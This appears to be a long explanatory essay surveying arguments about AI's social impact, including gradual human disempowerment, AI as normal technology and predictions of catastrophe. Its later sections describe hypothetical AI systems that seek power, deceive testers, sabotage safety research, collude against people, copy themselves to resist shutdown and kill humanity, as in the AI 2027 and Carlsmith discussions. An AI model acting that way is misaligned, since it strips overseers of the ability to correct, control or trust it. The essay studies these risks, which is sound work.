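Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could also lose power to the machines. Owners who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind those who didn't, and some AI systems might in effect come to own themselves. This step, from a few powerful people to none, is the weakest in the argument. They point to the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its wealth. That example shows that owning property is not enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly, but the aristocrats lost to other people, not to machines. An owner who cannot follow an AI manager's reasoning can still see poor results and replace the manager.

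### How one loss leads to another

Elected governments have often restrained companies, so people who lost influence over the economy might hope to make up for it through politics. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies also influence governments and the public. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI-run firms could do the same with much more money and more persuasive advertising.

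The remedies can also create new dependence. If a government replaces lost wages with public payments, people need that government to stay benevolent. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would limit the government's power, but voters whose opinions AI had shaped might use that control badly.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches more people than ever but who have limited influence in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues would regard a permanent loss of human influence as an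 existential catastrophe, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their place in society. That assumption is doubtful. Households that lose their wages buy less, so many of the companies that pay for AI would earn less. Mass unemployment could also bring riots, bank failures or a government elected to shut down data centres, any of which might slow AI down while people still had the power to change course. This doesn't refute the argument, because AI-run firms might find other customers, including one another and the state. But people would probably lose power less smoothly than the theory suggests, and would have more chances to stop the process.

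### Too much government or too little

In the tax example, the government gains power relative to its citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier worry about that too in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), but they think a free society could equally fail because its government became too weak. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan", and one that cannot keep order or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan". *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places Britain and the United States inside the corridor, China since 1949 on the despotic side and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the absent states.

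AI could make a state despotic partly by making it easier to watch people. Most laws are written on the assumption that officials will overlook small offences, since nobody can police everything. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the rolling stop, in which a driver slows at an empty junction without quite stopping. It is illegal in the United States but common. Tesla designed its driving software to do the same, but recalled the feature in 2022 after the American road safety regulator raised concerns. With software monitoring every camera, a government could likewise enforce every law on every person. If AI systems also replaced most officials, fewer people would be in a position to refuse a bad order, and control could pass to whoever directed the systems.

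The opposite failure is a government that can no longer carry out its decisions. This could occur if firms, activists and criminals adopted AI faster than the government did. They could use it to set up financial structures too complicated for tax inspectors to follow, or to create false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might do more business than any agency could monitor. Groups of people and machines might also organise themselves better than the state and start to take over its work. Voters would still elect the government, and no single machine or ruler would be in charge.

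Protecting against one failure can make the other more likely. Strong encryption, for example, shields dissidents from the police but also helps people launder money. Bullock and colleagues don't predict either failure, and they think AI could make government fairer, for instance in tax collection. The IRS audits many poor families who claim a certain tax credit, partly because its simple software can handle only simple returns. A more capable system could take these families' circumstances into account and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

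### Democracies that grew rich on oil

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is "rentier states", which get their money from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Their governments need less from citizens, who in turn take less part in politics. They can also buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it found a large oil field in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Its government saves much of the oil money in a public fund, under rules that parliament set.

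Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Whether a country had strong institutions before it had oil may explain part of the disagreement. Norway had an elected parliament and a professional civil service well before it found oil, while several of the Gulf monarchies became rich before they had comparable institutions. Today's democracies already have such institutions, so they would face AI from a starting point more like Norway's.

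Defenders of the disempowerment argument can reply that oil replaced only some of what the Norwegian state needed from its people. Norwegians still work, pay taxes, teach and serve in the police, and someone has to persuade them to keep doing so. Advanced AI might help arrest protesters and draft laws, which oil can't do. So Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from its workers, but much weaker evidence that it could survive if the state could do without its workers, soldiers and officials all at once.

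### Laws that reserve decisions to people

Another reply is that parliaments can forbid machines to make certain decisions. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse important decisions that a machine has made alone. A country could go further and require every trial to have a human judge and every order to fire to come from a human officer.

Kulveit and colleagues support rules like these but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country with strict rules may fall behind one without them. A rule can also remain in force after it has stopped working. An official who must approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She will probably approve nearly all of them, and will find it hard to justify any rejections.

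Still, societies have long kept some expensive rules. Bans on child labour deprived factory owners of cheap workers, and countries that adopted them went on to become rich. But workers won many of these protections when employers and governments needed their labour. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and note that democracies responded in the early twentieth century with social security and formal collective bargaining. If people lost this leverage, they might struggle to win new protections or defend old ones. Legislators who want to reserve decisions for people therefore have good reason to act while the economy still depends on most workers.

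### AI that speaks for citizens

AI might also help people keep their influence by acting for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could argue for a person's interests and keep pace with other machines. Bullock and colleagues discuss a similar idea, the "digital twin", an AI model of one citizen's views. A twin could comment on planning applications or vote on minor laws that the citizen has no time to read. Bullock and colleagues think that if the twin represented her correctly in 99 percent of cases, it would be reasonable to let it stand in for her when she was too busy or knew too little.

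Whether 99 percent accuracy is good enough depends on how the errors are distributed. Random errors would mostly cancel out across millions of voters. But if everyone's twin ran on the same company's model, many of the errors might favour the same side. Suppose 51 percent of voters support a proposal and 49 percent oppose it. If the twins wrongly record 1 percent of the electorate as opponents when they are supporters, the vote ends in a tie. A company or government that could adjust the model could decide close votes without anybody noticing. Bullock and colleagues also worry about dignity, because people who leave politics to a proxy may lose the chance to take part in it meaningfully.

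Even a perfect delegate would solve only part of the problem, because telling a government exactly what its citizens wanted would not make the government need them. Delegates would help most where citizens still had votes, property or legal rights and lacked only the time or expertise to use them.

People would arguably still be making the decisions under such a system as long as they could dismiss their delegates, much as a client decides when she hires a lawyer. But a client can usually tell whether she has won her case. A citizen whose delegate conducted ten thousand small negotiations a year would find it much harder to tell how well it had served her, and might have to ask another AI system.

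## The claim that AI continues the Industrial Revolution

Some writers think AI could matter as much as electricity did, but expect people to spend decades reorganising their work and institutions around it. They argue that forecasts of explosive growth and of lost human control, which both begin with machines that can do what people do, leave out most of what happens between an invention and a changed society. Some of them add that the great break in history came with industry, and that AI is the latest stage of industrialisation.

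### What "normal" means

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though the title has misled many people into thinking "normal" means minor. In slides with the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most work will eventually consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. He compares this to the near-total redefinition of work in the Industrial Revolution.

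Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They argue that improvements in AI affect society through a long chain of causes, and that both benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that people get many chances to shape the effects, and so need to worry less about how quickly AI systems improve.

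The length of the chain also makes the effects hard to predict. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor found his forecasts of the technology eerily accurate, but he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has conceded. This is a single case, and it should also make people wary of confident forecasts that the effects will be slow.

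### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan divides the path from invention to social change into four stages. His example of an invention is the large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, like those that power today's chatbots.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
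| Products | A code editor that uses AI | Studies of how much the product helps | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

Building an AI model that passes the bar exam is only the first stage, and legal work differs from answering exam questions. A company still has to build a research tool that doesn't invent cases. Lawyers then have to learn which of its answers to check. Finally, courts may have to decide who is liable for a bad filing, and law firms may have to stop charging by the hour.

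*Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the thesis, explains why people who watch only the first stage tend to overestimate AI. The easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles the complicated work professionals do.

Narayanan also thinks slow adoption holds back invention. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. This argument is stronger for driving than for mathematics or programming, where an AI system can check its own attempts without waiting for customers to use it.

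His model for the last stage is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, when a typical large factory had one steam engine that drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. In 1900, a better motor would have done little for a factory that still had this layout. The large gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work rather than around the shafts, and could stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, new routines and different training, and American factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

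The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison for AI, but he would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. Someone who generalised from computers would expect a briefer gain from AI than one who generalised from electric motors.

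### Limits that better AI would not remove

If the longest delays come from organisations and laws, an AI system that redesigned itself would not shorten them much. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious. A more intelligent AI system could propose a better design, but it could not make the institutions adopt it.

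Radiology is another of Narayanan's examples. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists outperform AI at any particular skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and another co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He denied that advanced AI would spread slowly or that AI progress has strict speed limits, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had said so little about AI that improves itself. In September 2025, they answered that they barely discuss it because it would not remove the external obstacles, and that researchers were nowhere near achieving it. A year later, Chan and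 colleagues judged that the newest systems were probably approaching the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that highly capable AI systems could solve their own deployment problems by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might be able to tell a factory owner how to rearrange the building. A new firm could also organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were still retraining their staff. However, neither adaptable systems nor new firms would get a medicine approved or change a liability law, and organised opposition to AI could add further delays.

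The argument for expecting delay is weakest inside AI companies, because they can use a new system for AI research without first persuading outside customers. The four stages are therefore a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion than to doubt that hospitals, courts and farms would change soon after one.

### People with AI as a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology sets no fixed limit on human ability, because people become more capable as their tools improve. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

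*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post from 2026, objects that they have made this true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Its example is chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams that paired a human with a computer, saying they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to the post, the human partner had become useless.

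Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player can now do little better than defer to the machine, but they think few tasks reward calculation as much as chess does. They believe trained people already forecast elections nearly as well as possible, for example. The post replies that protein structure prediction had also seemed stuck, at about 40 percent accuracy, until the program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. This shows that a long period without human improvement isn't good evidence of a limit, though it doesn't show that elections are as predictable as proteins. Where AI does far outperform people, a person who can only accept its answers is in much the same position as the regulator in Harari's financial example.

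### Slow change can still be a change in kind

The post concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Its main objection is that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from all earlier ones. Slow adoption results from how institutions work and is weak evidence about the technology they are adopting.

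Farming and the Industrial Revolution, the two accepted changes in kind, support this objection. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and British incomes grew only modestly in the first decades of industrialization. A long delay therefore can't show whether AI is more like electricity or the Industrial Revolution.

The post's argument for a change in kind is weaker. It argues that earlier technologies helped people think and act, while AI can imitate thought and might one day do any kind of work. That is a real difference, but AI could have this ability for decades before it changed who does the work or who makes the decisions. The post also warns that people who reason only from past changes can never foresee a greater one. This is true, but it applies equally to every new technology, and most have not changed history in kind.

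Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that they don't try to see that far ahead. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would be like, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They don't claim that AI progress will stop after the period they describe. Someone could therefore accept their thesis about the next few decades and still expect a change in kind by 2100.

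Even the future they describe may not seem normal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect that chief executives will be able to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. That would come close to the loss of control over companies that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Safety needs a separate argument

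Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic change because firms and institutions adapt slowly. Their case for safety rests mainly on control, which means restricting what an AI system can do, whatever its aims, for instance by limiting its access to other computers. They think control doesn't look especially hard and doesn't require first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. They say the two arguments barely overlap, so a person can consistently accept one and reject the other.

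The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but he expects it to become dangerous quickly in many fields and thinks this could justify extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in their newsletter in May 2026, acknowledging that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to change its working practices. Slow diffusion therefore offers little reassurance about misuse. The danger depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen society's defences.

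### What would count against the thesis

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis strikes many readers as almost tautological, and they call it a very weak claim. They think anyone who accepts the long chain of causes between AI and its effects already agrees with them. They write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis. They also regard surprising social effects as typical of powerful technologies, so it can seem that nothing could prove them wrong.

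They reply that the thesis is worth stating because it contradicts the belief in imminent superintelligence, which seems just as self-evident to the people who hold it. They accept that they could be mistaken, and that the mistake would probably lie in the whole framework and not just its details. They think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They did make a testable forecast when the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, saying it would look pretty much like 2025.

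Kapoor and Narayanan also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. For long, complicated tasks, they recommend close study of individual cases, which they call "open-world evaluations". In May 2026, for example, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

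These indicators mostly measure what AI can do, while the thesis is mainly about what happens afterwards. A better test would measure how long firms take to reorganise around AI once it can do a job. Suppose the leaderboard showed in 2028 that agents could handle nearly all bookkeeping. If most firms had reorganised their accounts departments around agents by 2030, and other fields followed as quickly, Narayanan's prediction that AI's transformative effects will take decades would be wrong. If the changes took until 2050, he would have been right. The other half of the thesis recommends that people treat AI as a tool under their control. That advice could be unwise, but it isn't a prediction that a test like this could prove false.

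### A Singularity that began with industry

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, make a different case for continuity in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in May 2026. They argue that the Singularity, which Vinge expected machines to bring about, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They call the period since then the Long Industrial Revolution and regard AI as its newest stage.

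Farrell and Shalizi see machines as only part of the history of industrialisation. A national railway needs timetables, accounts and managers as well as locomotives. During the industrial era, people built markets, bureaucracies and democracies large enough for millions of strangers to act together. Farrell and Shalizi call these institutions social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations between people. People who suffered under them often found them monstrous, and talked about "the market" or "the state" as if it had a mind and plans. Farrell and Shalizi think that people who describe AI as a new kind of being are repeating this mistake. They argue that a language model connects its user with the many people who wrote its training text, though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine.

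The Long Industrial Revolution is open to the same charge as the normal-technology thesis, perhaps more so. A historian could call almost anything after 1800 another stage of the Industrial Revolution, including a handover of government to machines. Farrell and Shalizi say they are neither predicting the future nor testing their view against its rivals. They want the debate to focus on what AI is already doing to institutions rather than on whether it will transform the human condition. Their essay is therefore more useful as an account of how large institutions work than as evidence that AI will not bring a break with the past.

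### How summaries hold large societies together

People in a village can know one another well enough to decide whom to trust. A government can't know fifty million citizens that well, so it relies on what Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings, summaries that keep a few features of a complicated reality and discard the rest. Even macaques use a simple kind when they exchange signals of submission, which let each animal judge whom it could beat without remembering every past fight.

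Markets depend on prices, which let a baker buy flour without knowing about the harvest. Bureaucracies sort people into categories, such as those of a census, and democracies use opinion surveys to find out roughly what the public wants. According to Farrell and Shalizi, a language model is also a coarse-graining, a simplified summary of the patterns in an enormous body of human writing. It is new because people can query the summary in ordinary language and use it to produce new text.

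Every summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to leave out can make some people richer at the expense of others. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so buyers did not have to inspect it themselves. This made trade much easier, but it also helped the owners of the grain elevators, the large warehouses that bought and stored the crop.

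Suppose the top grade allows up to 3 percent dirt and sells for $1 a bushel, while the next grade sells for 80 cents. An elevator owner buys 200 bushels with 1 percent dirt for $200, and 100 bushels with 6 percent dirt for $80. Mixed together, the 300 bushels contain about 2.7 percent dirt, so he can sell them all as top grade for $300. He has made $20 without cleaning any grain. The farmer with the cleaner wheat receives nothing extra for it, because the grade does not record how clean it is. Farmers sensed that the system was cheating them but found it hard to explain how.

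AI could make such complaints even harder to explain. A farmer could at least find out what the grades were, but often nobody can say in human terms which features of a case an AI system has left out. Developers also train these systems to do well on average, which makes them do worse in rare situations. An experienced benefits official who meets a family whose circumstances fit none of the rules may realise that the rules need rethinking, whereas an AI system might put the family into the nearest familiar category without indicating any uncertainty.

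### Why no optimiser can settle a trade-off

Farrell and Shalizi use this account to criticise Bullock and colleagues, who suggest that AGI could overcome the limits of human officials by handling every task quickly and dispassionately. That would work if officials only carried out clear orders, but they also have to choose between goals that share no common measure. An optimiser, a program that searches for the highest score, can't make that choice until somebody has decided how to combine the goals into one score.

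The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s and 1940s, had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the economy. Suppose such an agency can afford either road repairs, which would employ 500 people this winter and later add $1 million to the local economy, or a dam, which would employ 200 people this winter and later add $3 million. If the agency values each winter job at $5,000, the dam is worth more, at $4 million against $3.5 million for the roads. If it values each job at $10,000, the roads are worth more, at $6 million against $5 million. A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, but more computing power cannot determine how much a winter job is worth compared with future growth.

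The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that people will keep making such choices. Human officials can't find an objectively correct value either, and they choose one anyway. If a government let an AI system choose, the system would also apply some value, perhaps one that nobody had examined. So the argument undermines the hope that AI could take the politics out of government, but people might still hand political decisions to machines.

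Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will simply strengthen whoever is at the top. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If the leaders relied on AI-written reports instead, officials could slant the documents the AI reads. Bad information contributed to famine under Mao, when provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

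They make what they call a hesitant bet that bureaucracies that use language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope and critics fear. They expect more conflict over these systems, even when the people who lose out can't say exactly what the AI has done to them.

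## The prediction that AI will end in catastrophe

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, in which it called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's press release listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement gave no cause, date or probability, so people could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 90 percent.

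People who predict a catastrophe usually accept two premises of the transformation theses. They expect very capable AI systems to arrive and to gain wide power. Their prediction also requires that the systems' goals conflict with people's, that people fail to correct the problem, and that the loss is permanent.

### Goals that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make the boldest case for catastrophe in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their argument, which starts with how companies make AI systems. Engineers begin with billions of random numbers and let an automated process adjust them repeatedly until the language model gives good answers, rather than writing the rules for those answers themselves.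 Afterwards, they can read every number and still not know how the model will behave in a new situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rewarding a behaviour does not determine the goal behind it. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, and people developed a taste for sugar as a result. They later used modern chemistry to make sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. Developers similarly reward an AI system for answers that people approve of. The system might come to pursue signs of approval, and a more powerful version could get these most reliably by drugging people. Or it might pursue something stranger that has little to do with human welfare.

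Such a system would not need to hate people to harm them. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests for the land. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use the resources people depend on in the same way, and to win if people resisted. It could copy itself almost instantly and work around the clock. It could pay or blackmail people to act for it, break into the computers that run power grids, and later control robots directly. Nobody can say which of these it would do, just as nobody can predict the moves the chess program Stockfish will use to beat a human player, though everyone knows it will win.

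This comparison leaves out the starting position. Stockfish begins with as many pieces as its opponent, and a strong player with enough extra pieces can beat it. An AI system begins with whatever money, machines and access people have given it. So the argument is most convincing if AI has already gained wide power, which many believers in transformation also expect to happen.

MIRI's *The problem* (2025) adds that not knowing a superintelligence's goals is no reason for optimism, because most possible goals would be very bad for people. This inference is too quick, because training does not pick a goal at random from all the possible ones. To show that a bad goal is likely, MIRI needs the argument about sugar and sucralose, and counting possible goals adds little to that argument.

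MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The forecast is conditional, as is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people can still stop, and they cite the Cold War and the ozone layer as dangers that humanity handled well. *Book Review*, a sympathetic review, makes the weaker claim that "everyone (probably) dies". It still concludes that building superintelligence under anything like present conditions would be highly unwise, so the advice against building it does not depend on near-certainty.

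### Six probabilities multiplied together

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, offers a way to combine doubts about the steps of this argument when each step seems plausible but not certain. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they accurately model what they could gain from power over people.

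The last property matters because power is useful for almost any goal. A system that had to finish a large research project, for example, could do more with extra computers and nothing if somebody switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. A planning system with the wrong goal might try to spread and to defeat the people containing it, while nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to do either.

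He split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true, so he could multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Type | Probability, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | Shared | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | Shared | 80% | 52% |
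| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | Additional | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Additional | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Additional | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | Additional | 95% | 5.1% |

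Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The table shows how much the two kinds of claim can differ in probability. On the original numbers, the shared premises have a 52 percent chance of being true together. If they are true, the additional premises have about a 10 percent chance of being true together. Someone who was certain that such systems were coming and accepted Carlsmith's other numbers would therefore still see about a 90 percent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

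The exact figures are very uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. The method also tends to produce a lower answer when the list of premises is longer, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives each premise 90 percent gets 73 percent with three premises and 53 percent with six. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he admitted that he had grown used to his first answer.

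He also had doubts about the prediction of catastrophe, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed, and because most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried about it.

A person would need to give these six premises an average probability of more than 98 percent to reach MIRI's 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares are that confident because they don't judge the steps separately. They regard the outcome as an "easy call", like Stockfish's victory, once something far more capable than people pursues a different goal. Carlsmith's approach seems better suited to the evidence, since the chance that training produces a harmful goal and the chance that people notice in time depend on different facts.

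### Objections to the additional premises

One objection to the comparison with evolution is that developers, unlike evolution, have a plan and can test a system, find a fault and train it again. Carlsmith thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before anyone used the system.

Pessimists reply that testing reveals only how a system behaves in tests. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a system and discards nine because they lie. The tenth may be honest, or it may lie only where nobody can check. Carlsmith considers deliberate deception possible but fairly specific, since the system would have to pursue goals that extend beyond the test and also avoid detection. He adds a more ordinary danger, that a company might knowingly use an unreliable system because it is profitable and a rival is about to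 release one. The premise about conflicting goals therefore doesn't depend entirely on AI systems deceiving their makers.

Even if some systems did seek power, people might stop them. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would be terrible but would not come close to ending human control. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, such as AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure. Governments could respond with recalls, new laws or international bans. People have held back from profitable or powerful technologies before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have largely refrained from cloning humans.

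These corrections take time, however, and AI that automates its own development might leave little. They also cost money. If a safe system is slower or more expensive than a risky one, cautious companies lose business unless everyone accepts the same limits. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years because open defiance would get it shut down, so a lack of small failures would not prove it safe. Carlsmith gives only a 40 percent chance that people permanently lose power, even assuming the trillion dollars of damage. That seems reasonable, because the replies show how correction could fail but not that it would.

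The loss might also not be permanent. People could confine a rogue system to part of the economy or reach a compromise with it. Carlsmith doubts that either arrangement would last, because a system that had already gained power against people's wishes would probably keep gaining more. For example, it might make so many backup copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet.

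Some optimists would accept even a permanent loss, because they expect any sufficiently intelligent system to discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith answers with the example of a chess program built to lose. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win or reduce poverty. He thinks sharing power with AI might be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately. He gives this last premise a 95 percent probability, though he admits he hasn't thought about it very much.

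His calculation covers only AI systems that seek power. It leaves out the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen without any system seeking power.

### One boom with two endings

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) shows how much can depend on whether people correct a problem in time. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Its story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research and stays slightly ahead of a Chinese rival.

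By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. Agent-4 therefore pursues research and influence and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. The safety team then finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings. This suggests but doesn't prove that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The Chinese company is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

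In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and officials come to rely on it. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree on a peace treaty under which a joint successor replaces them both, but the real bargain is between the two systems and excludes people. In mid-2030 the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons to take the land they live on.

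In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Outside experts question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another and shut the system down. OpenBrain then builds a less capable system that reasons in plain English, so people can follow what it is doing, and uses it to develop safer successors. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028. People survive and go on to settle the solar system.

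In both endings, growth speeds up about thirtyfold, AI systems take over most work, governments pay generous incomes to people who lose their jobs, and new medicines arrive every week. The transformation thesis would be true in either ending, but the prediction of extinction would be true in only one.

The AI 2027 scenario illustrates a logical point, but it is much weaker as evidence about what will happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explains that they wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. When the writers published it, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

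Critics disagree about which ending is less believable. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the race ending gives extraordinary powers to only one side. It argues that people with such advanced technology would also have far better defences, so a biological attack might well fail. But those defences would work only if people had AI systems they could trust. In the race ending, the American and Chinese systems have already made their bargain, and no rival system remains to help people.

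Kokotajlo's team has since described the course it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox introduce. In the plan, the United States and China strike a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a team member, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Growth would still roughly double every year under the plan, so trying to prevent a catastrophe does not require giving up the transformation.

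### Catastrophe through misuse or war

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while doing what its user asked. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders what worries them most, almost all describe a deadly pathogen that a malicious person creates with AI's help. Axios considers this plausible but not likely.

*AI 2027* describes the same danger arising well before superintelligence. In July 2027, outside testers retrain a cheap model on public data about biological weapons, and it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The model refuses such requests on OpenBrain's computers, but thieves who stole a copy could retrain it as the testers did. Giving an AI system the right goals would not prevent this if somebody else could change them.

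War requires even less from the technology. In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders consider attacking because they fear that America's lead in AI will soon be impossible to overcome. A government could start a nuclear war over such a fear even if the AI system never worked, no machine disobeyed anyone, and the economy had not changed in kind.

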